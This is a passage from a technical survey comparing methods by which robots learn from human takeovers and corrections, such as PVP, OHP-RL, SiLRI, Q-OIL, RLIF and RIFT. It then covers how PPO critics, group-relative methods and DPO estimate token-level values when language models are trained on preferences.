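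This affects what a learner can infer when nobody intervenes. The rates in the table and the number of failing plans imply that about 26% of the uncorrected trials would be failures with the worse robot, compared with 1% with the better one. The published figures are 4.1% and 7.1%, which don't fit the study's other rates. If the calculation from the table is right, a lack of intervention is least reliable as a sign of success early in training, when the agent fails most and a critic has the least other evidence.

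### Reaction delay and the faulty step

Even a person who objects to one particular action needs time to respond. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022), the operator took two seconds on average, or about 15 robot actions, so the robot's last action before a takeover may have nothing to do with the mistake. The researchers therefore gave the 15 steps before each takeover no weight when they trained the policy to imitate the data. Performance fell when they treated these steps as ordinary robot behaviour.

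EIL also marks 15 steps, but the number doesn't transfer between robots. A two-second delay covers 20 steps at ten actions per second and 100 steps at fifty. The delay also varies between people, and this estimate comes from a single operator.

People may also delay intervening on purpose. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels until it got stuck. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with moderate or substantial experience, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Only five participants were in the most experienced group, and each person could intervene only once per tunnel, which may have encouraged waiting. In the block-placing data, 2,709 of 3,585 first corrections, about three-quarters, came in the last tenth of the planned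 path. A window based on reaction time would miss a mistake that the person noticed much earlier and tolerated.

When a designer penalises the wrong steps before a human takeover, the harm to the critic's value estimates is partly hidden. Suppose the mistake happened 15 steps before the takeover and the designer penalises only the last five. Bellman backups carry the penalties to earlier steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty keeps about 90% of its size over ten steps. The faulty action therefore loses value, but so do the sound actions before it, and the critic cannot tell them apart unless the agent later tries the sound actions without making the mistake.

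Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues also tried to use the delay in a critic. They trained implicit Q-learning with a reward of −0.25 for each step in the 15-step window, +0.25 for each human step and 1 for success. It performed worse than their imitation method. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning values from data in which every episode ends in success, but the rewards may be another reason. With gamma at 0.99, a 50-step takeover would yield a discounted reward of about 9.9, far more than the 1 for success, creating the incentive Peng and colleagues warned about.

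### How good the corrections are

Whether a correction is good depends on what it is compared with. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, comparison with the robot's own action at that moment favoured the human only modestly, but a robot can still learn from this. If 60% of takeovers rank the two actions correctly and the errors are independent, the majority of 25 similar takeovers will be right about 85% of the time. But a single takeover is only slightly more informative than a coin toss, and averaging will not remove errors caused by an awkward control device or an operator's habit.

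The researchers also compared corrections with the reference agent's behaviour. When success earns a reward of 1 at the end, the value of an action is roughly gamma raised to the number of steps remaining, so values can be converted into steps. On average, the human's action during a takeover implied 3.16 times as many remaining steps as the reference agent's action in the same state. For full human demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91.

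The first figure is surprisingly high. One poor movement followed by optimal behaviour should add only a few steps, unless the goal is very close or the movement does lasting damage, such as dropping the object. The average may therefore depend heavily on a few such states, or on errors in the critic.

A second measure scores a whole takeover by dividing the reduction in steps to the goal by the length of the takeover. A 20-step takeover that brings the robot from 50 steps away to 40 scores 0.5, and one that leaves it 55 steps away scores −0.25. An expert would score about 1. In the human data, 83.0% of intervention segments scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below 0, meaning that those segments left the robot further from success by the critic's estimate.

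In a third comparison, the final policy's actions scored at least as high as the human's in the states where people had intervened. This is consistent with the human's action often beating the robot's at the time of the takeover, because the robot improved afterwards. But old corrections can then hinder training. PVP keeps training the value of the human's action towards +1 after the agent has found a better action, and PACT lowers its targets whenever the critic prefers the policy's action, even if the critic is right.

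Teegavarapu and colleagues think that people and robots often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, since both had success rates of about 70–80%. This explanation also points to a weakness in the scores, which all come from a reference critic that learned mostly from its own way of doing the task. If it always grasps from the left, it has to extrapolate the value of a grasp from the right, and it may underrate a good correction. The finished policy learned by similar methods and may favor the same solutions. A direct test would return the simulator to each takeover, carry out the human's action or the robot's, let the reference agent finish, and count the steps.

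Other studies, without this critic, also found that corrections vary in quality. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), 20 demonstrations of hanging up a decorative knot agreed closely while the operator picked up the knot but varied widely where the task needed precision. The paper's method keeps the policy close to the average human action where people are consistent and lets it depart further, guided by its own critic, where they are not. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. Inconsistent actions may all be good, because people may vary between several good solutions, but their average is still a bad target.

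Corrections are probably worst where the robot is hardest to control. The operators in *ROVE* fumbled at first partly because they had to match their posture to the humanoid robot's. A policy that imitated all of their corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations, and it copied their hesitation. Moving the penalty from the end of the fumbling to the start of the takeover lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials each, that is a difference of three successes, which is weak evidence for the exact placement. The worse results from imitating all corrections on both tasks are a better reason not to treat every human step as expert behaviour.

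### Preferences before and after the takeover

If a takeover is a judgement on recent behaviour, a learner can draw preferences from the whole episode instead of one pair of actions. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, did this with the 876 earlier corrections from the block-placing data. They fitted a value function to these preferences without rewards or Bellman targets, so the result is a proxy value.

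They assumed that people prefer the corrected path after a takeover to the one the robot had planned. One version compares the average values of the two paths, and another compares their values at 30 matching points. For behaviour before the takeover, they tested two hypotheses. Under monotonic decline, value falls at every step until the person intervenes. Under peak-and-drop, it rises to a peak and then falls. With four steps before a takeover, the order by value under the first hypothesis is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4. Under the second, if the peak is at step 2, the only known relations are that step 2 has a higher value than steps 1 and 3, and step 3 has a higher value than step 4. The peak's position is not observed, so training alternates between estimating it and refitting the values.

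The likelihood of each preference follows a probit model, which replaces the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model with the cumulative normal distribution:

loss = −log Φ( [V(preferred) − V(other)] / 0.1 )

A difference in value of 0.1 implies an 84% chance of the recorded preference, and a difference of 0.2 implies a 98% chance. The inputs to V describe the robot's motion relative to a possible goal. Training computes how well the preferences fit each of about 2,500 possible goals and adjusts V so that they fit best near the true goal.

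People's real values can't be observed, so Wang and Fitzgerald used two indirect tests of V. Goal inference measures how far the inferred distribution of goals is from one centred on the true goal. In correction forecasting, a second network uses the recent history of V to predict how long it will be until the person intervenes. Lower scores are better on both tests.

| Source of the preferences | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
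|---|---|---|
| After the takeover, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| After the takeover, whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Before the takeover, monotonic decline | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Before the takeover, peak-and-drop | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The correction is better evidence of where the person wants the block to go, while the behaviour before it is better evidence of when the person will step in. Using two value functions, one for each source, gave results close to the best on both tests, though not significantly better than the best single source. This method outperformed a version of MILE that the researchers had adapted to learn values, and its results held up on people whose corrections were not in the training data. Comparing neighbouring steps also worked better than comparing every earlier step with every later one, which suggests that a takeover provides little evidence about how moments far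 apart in time rank against each other.

Shuffling the order of the values before forecasting made the predictions worse for five of the six models. This supports the view that people respond to how a trial develops over time, which the earlier comparison of motion features did not test. The forecasts cover only trials in which someone intervened, so they predict when people intervene but not whether they will. The goal inference test also favours V, because training already used the true goals to shape it.

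The success of monotonic decline makes it less likely that V resembles a return. If a robot carries a block towards the board and then veers to the wrong hole, value should rise and then fall, as peak-and-drop assumes. A function that falls from the start may measure how close the person is to intervening. Used as a critic, it would penalise sound early steps because a takeover came later. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used their value functions to train a policy, so it is unknown whether the forecasts would lead to better behaviour.

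## Guiding the policy or its exploration instead of correcting the critic

People's corrections are often only slightly better than what the robot was about to do, and sometimes worse. If a method uses these corrections to adjust the critic's value estimates, Bellman backups spread any resulting errors to other states. Several recent methods therefore train the critic on the task reward alone and use human takeovers to change the policy or steer the robot's exploration.

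Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, argue most directly for guiding the policy instead of correcting the critic. HACO and PVP pass the human's comparisons to the actor through the critic, so the designer can't control how much a comparison counts relative to the task reward, and it may reach the actor weakened or distorted. A separate preference term in the actor's loss has its own weight, which the designer can reduce later, and the critic's values remain predictions of the task return. However, nothing corrects the critic if it overrates the mistakes before a rescue, the fault that PACT addresses.

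### A preference loss with a gate

OHP-RL trains an ordinary SAC critic on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, using only actions that the robot or the human carried out. At each step of a takeover, the program also records the action that the policy proposed. If the policy now chooses action a, the preference part of the actor's loss is

β(s) × (distance from a to the human's action − distance from a to the rejected action)

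where β(s), the gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that a network predicts for each state.

In the earlier example of an action with one component, the human chose 0 and the policy had chosen −0.5. The difference in distances is 0.5 at the rejected action, falls to −0.5 at the human's action, and stays at −0.5 for every action above 0. Unlike PACT's loss, this one doesn't push the policy past the human's action, but it doesn't hold the policy there either, so the critic determines how far the policy goes. The loss is also flat below −0.5, which is a weakness because a policy that errs further than before isn't pushed back toward the human's action.

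At takeover states, training moves the gate towards

σ( Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, policy's current action) )

where σ is the logistic function. In states where the robot acted alone, the target is 0. Mo and colleagues want the preference to fade once the critic rates the policy's action as highly as the human's. PACT uses the same difference in the opposite way. When the critic rates the policy's action higher, PACT lowers the critic's targets, on the assumption that the critic is wrong. OHP-RL reduces the weight of the preference, on the assumption that the policy has outgrown the correction.

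If a rescue has misled the critic, OHP-RL therefore weakens the preference where the policy most needs it. But the effect is small, because with a single reward of 1, Q-values should lie roughly between 0 and 1, which keeps the gate's target at takeover states between 0.27 and 0.73. A misleading gap of 0.2 lowers the target only from 0.5 to 0.45. This limited range also means that an accurate critic can't switch off a bad correction. The target of 0 probably has a larger effect. If the robot now passes unaided through a state where it once needed help, the gate has to fit both targets, and it settles at 0.25 if they have equal weights and the takeover target is 0.5.

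An ablation on the easiest task, pressing a bell from above without tipping it over, fits this reading.

| Version of OHP-RL | Success (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100 | 2.4 |
| Gate learned, but with a constant target of 0.5 at takeovers | 100 | 3.0 |
| Gate fixed at 0.5 | 76 | 2.4 |
| Preference loss only, no task reward in the actor's loss | 34 | 7.0 |

Replacing the critic's judgement with a constant made the robot slower but no less successful. Fixing the gate everywhere cost 24 points.

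### Three tasks on a Franka arm

Mo and colleagues compared six methods on a Franka robot arm and then measured success without human help.

| Method | Press a bell (%) | Push a ball (%) | Move a sandbag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |
| SiLRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| PVP, modified | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| HIL-SERL | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| HG-DAgger | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HACO | 0 | 6 | 4 |

OHP-RL clearly does better than HIL-SERL on the two harder tasks. The comparison with PVP is less informative because Mo and colleagues altered PVP. They labelled only the first step of each takeover and reduced the label from 1 to 0.1, to limit the distortion of a critic that also had to predict a sparse reward. Some change was reasonable, since a label of 1 equals the full value of finishing the task. But labelling one step at a tenth of the original value gives a much weaker signal, so these results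 provide little evidence about PVP as Peng and colleagues designed it. HACO ran without any task reward. Neither comparison moves the same preference signal between the actor and the critic, which would be necessary to test where it works better.

The closest rival to OHP-RL is SiLRI, which also does not correct its critic. All the success rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 trials per task. If so, OHP-RL succeeded only once more than SiLRI on the sandbag task, but twelve more times on the ball task. Mo and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs.

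They also tested cruder corrections. In the main sandbag experiment, the operator moved the robot back to a state near the desired path. In a second version, the operator only moved it away from the unsafe region. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A person who can recognise danger but can't demonstrate a good recovery is therefore more useful to OHP-RL than to SiLRI, though still less useful than a skilled operator.

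A preference term for the policy can take other forms. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) applies a logistic loss to preference pairs from human takeovers. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses the policy's existing imitation loss to compare how well the policy reproduces two short action sequences. This comparison suits policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. The method also keeps training the policy on the original demonstrations.

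### Holding the policy to consistent corrections

SiLRI, the method that Zhao, Jin and colleagues built around the varying consistency of corrections, fits a separate model of the human's actions, with a mean and a standard deviation for each state. The critic uses ordinary Bellman targets. The actor's loss is

[ −Q(s, policy's action) + λ(s) × (squared distance to the human's mean action) ] / (1 + λ(s))

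Here λ(s) is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that enforces a limit, and a network learns it for each state. The weight rises while the squared distance exceeds a tolerance of 6σ + 0.1 and falls once the distance is within it. σ is now the human's average standard deviation. For an action with six components between −1 and 1, a σ of 0.05 lets each component differ from the human's mean by about 0.26, and a σ of 0.2 lets each differ by about 0.47.

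Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested the varying imitation weight on a task in which a robot closes a rubbish bin. With a constant weight of 0.5, the robot learned as quickly at first, but its performance later fell as more poor corrections accumulated. Without any imitation, it reached a similar level to the full method, but about 13 minutes later.

In another test, a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to finish an episode, and the unskilled operator needed 125. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more between them. With one run per operator, the difference in averages is weak evidence that SiLRI performs better.

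The tolerance depends on whether people agree, not on whether they are right. If an operator always makes the same mistake, σ is small, so SiLRI keeps the policy close to that mistake.

Luo, Wang and colleagues object that a lasting imitation penalty can pull the policy away from better actions. This applies most to fixed penalties, since SiLRI's weight can fall towards zero when the policy is within the tolerance. Their method, ReF-HIL, learns a region around the human's actions and applies no imitation penalty inside it. Outside the region, it replaces the critic's value with the value of a human-like action minus a penalty that grows with distance. An untried action therefore can't get a higher value than the human's just because the critic extrapolated badly. ReF-HIL took 18 to 63 minutes of training to reach 90% success on its five tasks, and its final success rates of 91.7% to 100%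 were higher than SiLRI's. These results are serious evidence against leaving the critic uncorrected, though the method also uses recorded failures and a different kind of critic.

*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) refines SiLRI's idea by setting a separate tolerance for each component of the action. For example, if a person plugging in a charger always holds it at the same height but approaches from different angles, only the height should constrain the policy. BEE adjusts the actions of a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, compared with 57.5% for RLT, which uses human corrections without regard to their consistency. RLT did much better with about three times as much data, reaching 96.7% on the charger task, against BEE's 100%. The comparison didn't include SiLRI,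 so it doesn't show how much the separate tolerances add.

### Q-OIL: a bonus that doesn't travel backwards

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded from their study of supervisors that corrections are better treated as suggestions about what to try than as targets to copy. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives each human action a small bonus. Their tests with a single critic showed that this bonus can spread to the mistakes that cause supervisors to take over.

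In an example task, a robot can be at the start, stuck, or near the goal. From the start, the right move takes it near the goal, and a mistake leaves it stuck. When it is stuck, the human takes over and moves it near the goal. One more step finishes the task for a reward of 1. Gamma is 0.9, the bonus is 0.2, and the policy has learned to repeat the human's action when the robot is stuck.

| State and action | Task reward only | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
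|---|---|---|---|
| Near the goal: finish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stuck: the human's action | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Start: the right move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start: the mistake | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

With one critic, the Bellman target for the mistake is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, which is more than the right move is worth. The actor therefore learns to get stuck. Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The task critic uses only the task reward. The optimistic critic's target is

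task reward + bonus + γ × (task critic's value of the next state and action)

so the target for the mistake uses the 0.9 from the first column instead of 1.1. The human's action still gets its bonus, but the step before it gets nothing. The actor follows the optimistic critic, with a small imitation term that favours the human's actions.

In this example a bonus below 0.1 wouldn't reverse the ranking, and Q-OIL's standard bonus is only 0.025. But real takeovers last many steps. With a single critic and gamma at 0.99, a bonus of 0.025 per step could add up to 0.46 over a 20-step takeover, nearly half the reward for success. With two critics, Q-OIL's success rate in simulation was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

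The bonus also limits how much harm a bad correction can do through the critic. If the critic is accurate, the human's action can outrank a better one only when their task values differ by less than 0.025. Near the goal, about two wasted steps reduce task value by that much. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself, because takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the replay buffer. This is true on average, but a particular human action keeps its full bonus until the robot has repeated it alone, which may never happen. The imitation term doesn't fade either.

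The most informative baseline is the same algorithm with the bonus set to zero, which leaves ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the full algorithm with this baseline on tasks where the robot adjusted the actions of a pretrained vision-language-action model.

| Task | Success without the bonus (%) | Success with Q-OIL (%) | Steps under human control, without → with (%) |
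|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0 | 50 | 25.2 → 18.1 |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30 | 70 | 23.8 → 10.7 |

The bottle results come from 30 trials and the coffee results from only 10. Both versions learned to pick up the bottle and hand over the tube, so the gain came from the harder second half of each task.

On three tasks with a Franka arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than the baselines' for the same amount of training, with almost 30% less human effort, but one person supervised all the runs. In a separate experiment, four people supervised 48 runs of simulated robots on two tasks. Q-OIL again did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Q-OIL's advantage depends on how good the corrections are. With a simulated supervisor that always succeeded, most methods did well, including plain imitation. Q-OIL's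 lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, whose success rates were between 42% and 58%.

### A program that takes over from the supervisor

A learner can also use past takeovers to avoid requesting new ones. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a module that monitors the robot's estimated progress and intervenes when it stalls. The module's risk score is the total amount by which recent gains in value fell short of an expected rate, multiplied by 1 − V so that the score is lower near success. This resembles the pattern that Teegavarapu and colleagues found in human supervisors. When the score is high, the module searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar failure and moves the robot towards a good state that followed it.

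Adding the module to HIL-SERL raised average success on five real tasks from 81% to 88% and cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The reduction in human effort is the stronger result, because the gain in success is seven trials out of 100, with 20 trials per task. The module's recoveries also go into the replay buffer, where they could give mistakes undeserved credit, as human rescues do.

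*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) also predicts takeovers, but uses the prediction to discourage risky actions. The predicted risk enters only the actor's loss, so it doesn't alter the critic's estimate of the task return.

### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* uses no task reward. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step before each takeover and 0 to every other step, and trains a standard RL algorithm on these rewards. The critic then predicts the negative of the discounted number of future takeovers. The agent can't gain by provoking a takeover, and Bellman backups can propagate the penalty to mistakes that happened well before the person reacted.

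This suits the simulated supervisors described earlier, whose value function can be better than their own actions. A driver who brakes hard just before a collision shows that something went wrong, even though the braking doesn't show the car how to drive. The table gives scores from the simulations, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
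|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping robot | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF can greatly outperform the supervisor if the supervisor is a good judge. The learned policy was worse when the value function used to decide the takeovers was less accurate. Random takeovers carry no information about the task, yet RLIF still scored 75 with them on the hopping robot, so part of its success there must come from something other than the supervisor's judgment. With a human supervisor, a real robot learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

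*RLIF* also gives a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the judge's policy, shortfall of the supervisor's policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

The judge's policy is the one that the value function evaluates, δ is how much worse than the supervisor's action an action must be to prompt a takeover, and ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. For DAgger, the classic method of imitating corrections, the corresponding bound contains only the supervisor's shortfall. But under the takeover rule in *RLIF*, a policy identical to the supervisor's would prompt no more takeovers than the judge's policy, so an agent that only avoids takeovers could settle on the supervisor's policy. This is hard to reconcile with the bound when the supervisor judges much better than they act and δ is small.

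### What avoiding takeovers leaves open

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain this gap. They describe each policy by its occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The occupancies of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The takeover rate is a weighted sum of these shares, so the policies with the lowest takeover rate make up one face of the polytope. That face may be a single point or very large.

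If the supervisor interrupts every departure from the best policy, only that policy avoids takeovers, so avoiding them solves the task. Avoiding takeovers is not enough if the supervisor in the corridor example interrupts the agent only for waiting in square 3. An agent that always steps forward from square 1 then earns 0.729 and one that waits in square 1 forever earns nothing, but neither is ever interrupted.

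Most algorithms still have to pick one policy from the face. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, if some policy avoids all takeovers, RLIF with a very small bonus for varied behaviour picks the most varied such policy, as if the task had no reward. Their own method, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy, usually one trained on demonstrations, and penalises departures from it. It minimises

takeover rate + ω × (distance from the earlier policy)

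The earlier policy has a distance of zero, so its total is just its takeover rate. The minimum can't be higher than that, so the new policy can't have more takeovers than the earlier one. RLIF has no such guarantee if its bonus for variety is too large. The guarantee covers takeovers but not success at the task. In the corridor, a starting policy that waits a fifth of the time would learn not to wait in square 3 but would keep waiting about as often elsewhere.

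In a lunar landing game, a simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. Delaying the reactions of a supervisor who compared action values by 32 steps cut RLIF's rate of successful landings from 62% to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. Unnecessary stops did more harm than missed ones. When they interrupted 99% of otherwise successful episodes, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

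These tests put RLIF at a disadvantage because each takeover ended the episode, so RLIF got no data on the supervisor's recovery. RIFT depends on what the earlier policy has learned. It made no meaningful difference when Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy that was trained only to avoid takeovers and landed almost half the time. They ran no tests with human supervisors.

### When the human is wrong

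The methods differ most in how they handle a bad correction.

| Method | Where the signal goes | Effect of a bad correction |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | Critic's values | Training keeps raising the value of the human's action, and backups spread the error to earlier steps |
| PACT | Critic's targets and the actor's loss | Earlier steps lose value for as long as the critic rates the policy's action higher |
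| OHP-RL | Actor's loss | The pull weakens as the critic rates the policy's action higher, but never disappears through the critic alone |
| SiLRI | Limit on the policy | The pull weakens if people disagree, and stays strong if they all make the same mistake |
| Q-OIL | Second critic, which guides the actor, and a small imitation term | The human's action keeps a small bonus, which doesn't reach earlier steps |
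| RLIF | Reward, in place of the task reward | A clumsy recovery does little direct harm, but a needless takeover penalises sound behaviour |
| RIFT | Reward, balanced against an earlier policy | As for RLIF, but the earlier policy limits the change |

Keeping the signal out of the task critic makes a bad correction easier to undo. If the designer removes the preference term from OHP-RL or the bonus from Q-OIL, the remaining critic has learned only from the task reward. The corrections still affect the critic indirectly, because they change which actions the robot tries and which policy the critic evaluates.

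This protection is most useful when corrections are poor and the critic is fairly accurate. It is a disadvantage when people are right and the critic is wrong, because OHP-RL and Q-OIL both use the critic to judge whether the human's action was worth following. PACT's ablation favours correcting the critic, but Liu and colleagues ran it on the task where doing so could help most. Neither the OHP-RL nor the Q-OIL experiments included PACT, so there is little evidence about which approach works better when the critic's errors are smaller.

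## Preferences and value estimates in language models

We can treat a language model as an agent whose actions are tokens (words or parts of words). The state is the text so far, and the next state is the text with the chosen token added, so the state and action fully determine the next state. When a human takes over from a robot, the robot's critic learns roughly where the problem occurred. But a person judging a language model usually compares two complete answers to the same prompt, and each answer may contain hundreds of actions.

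### One score for a whole answer

In the standard procedure, a reward model learns from the comparisons. The language model then trains on the predicted reward with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. The reward model scores only the finished answer, so every earlier token has a reward of 0, apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The preferences train only the reward model, and the critic has to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward.

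The critic reads each partial answer and predicts the final score. It usually trains on Bellman targets, as *Start Classifying* (2026) describes. With a discount factor of 1, and leaving the drift penalty aside, the advantage of a token is the change in value it causes:

A(token) = V(text with the token) − V(text before it)

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives the example of an answer that should list the first ten Fibonacci numbers but contains 10 where 8 belongs. Suppose an accurate critic predicts a score of 1 up to that point and −1 afterwards. The wrong token then has an advantage of −2, and the correct numbers before it have advantages near 0. In practice, PPO blends this one-step estimate with longer ones. The longest is the final score minus the current value, which also gives −2 to every token before the mistake.

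### How accurate the critics are

The best measurements come from mathematics, where the reward is whether the final answer is correct. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated the true value of each partial solution by having a 7-billion-parameter model finish it 256 times. The PPO critic's prediction was within 0.05 of this estimate for few partial solutions early in training and for 65% of them late in training. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five next steps sampled from the same partial solution. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution.

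This critic explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, so it looked well trained by the usual measure. Much of that variance probably comes from differences in difficulty between problems. A critic can predict those differences without identifying which next step is better, and the policy needs that information.

A larger critic doesn't seem to estimate value more accurately. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, with ten runs per size. The average error was about the same at every size and varied widely between runs. They argue that some value functions are too complex to compute in a single pass through a network, and they built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The table shows how often each kind of critic picked the best of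 several candidate continuations.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

When prompted to estimate the same model's chance of success, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 even with hints about that model's ability, compared with 0.051 for the trained reasoning critic. GPT-5 is good at judging answers, but it had too little information about the model that would finish the answer.

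None of these tests used human preferences, which would add the reward model's errors to the critic's.

### Why group-relative methods drop the critic

A critic also takes a lot of memory, 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model in the *VinePPO* experiments. Group-relative methods do without one by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other answers. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, while RLOO gives 1 and −0.33.

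The group average estimates V at the prompt, and these methods have no estimate for any later state. Every token in an answer therefore gets the same advantage, including the correct numbers before the Fibonacci mistake. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats an argument that this is acceptable because gradients in language-model training are not noisy enough to justify PPO's precautions.

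The results suggest that dropping an ordinary critic reduces accuracy little, if at all. Over six mathematics benchmarks, Shan and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 50.2% for GRPO, 49.9% for RLOO and 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained critic. Their reasoning critic raised the average to 51.9%, but used about 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as standard PPO. *VinePPO* also drops the critic network, but estimates the value of each intermediate step by sampling nine continuations. It matched PPO's best accuracy in less time, despite slower iterations. So better value estimates help, though the gain from the reasoning critic was modest and came mostly from two of the six benchmarks.

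### DPO and the advantage hidden in a language model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the critic. It starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. The best policy for that objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

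loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. This derivation treats the whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the loss also makes sense token by token. By the identity behind contrastive preference learning, the best policy satisfies

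β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage. When we sum it over an answer, the intermediate values cancel and the value after the end is 0. The value of the prompt is the same for both answers, so subtracting one sum from the other leaves the difference in total reward, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "10" a probability of 10%. If training changes these to 80% and 2%, the implied advantages are 0.1 × log(0.8/0.6) = 0.03 and 0.1 × log(0.02/0.1) = −0.16. In this reading, human preferences replace the critic, so there is no separate value estimate for them to correct.

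This interpretation assumes that people choose by total reward, that both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end, and that each token has a predictable result. The last assumption fails in a conversation because what happens next includes the user's unpredictable reply. The advantage is also correct only if there are enough comparisons and training has found the policy that best fits them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, so the fact that a model has a hidden advantage is not evidence that the advantage matches what people want.

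Reading a language model's logits as Q-values also doesn't give a calibrated value. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. With β at 1, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11. The preference loss is therefore the same in both cases, but if we treat the logits as Q-values, V is 2.3 in the first case and 12.3 in the second.

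Even the direction in which an implied reward changes can be misleading. During DPO training, the implied reward of preferred answers often falls while their lead over rejected answers grows. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) also reports this pattern. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this happens because the implied reward, averaged over the reference model's own choices, equals −β times the divergence between the reference model and the model being trained, so it starts at 0 and must fall as the two models separate. Designers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, so the implied reward of those answers falls.

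The evidence that DPO finds the tokens that matter is mixed. In a qualitative example, Rafailov and colleagues inserted two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, and the implied rewards identified both. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a case where DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across tokens, and in *Se-DPO* (2026) the tokens with the largest implied rewards changed considerably during training. A search test was more encouraging, as keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which resembles the overestimation that comes from searching too hard for a high score.

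### Distilling a teacher's values

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, use the token-level reading to train a small model with help from a large one. Their method, TVKD, takes a teacher trained with DPO, treats its logits as Q-values, and computes V for each partial answer. The change in the teacher's V at each token then enters the student's loss:

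loss = −log σ( sum over preferred answer of [β log π − α × change in V] − the same sum over rejected answer )

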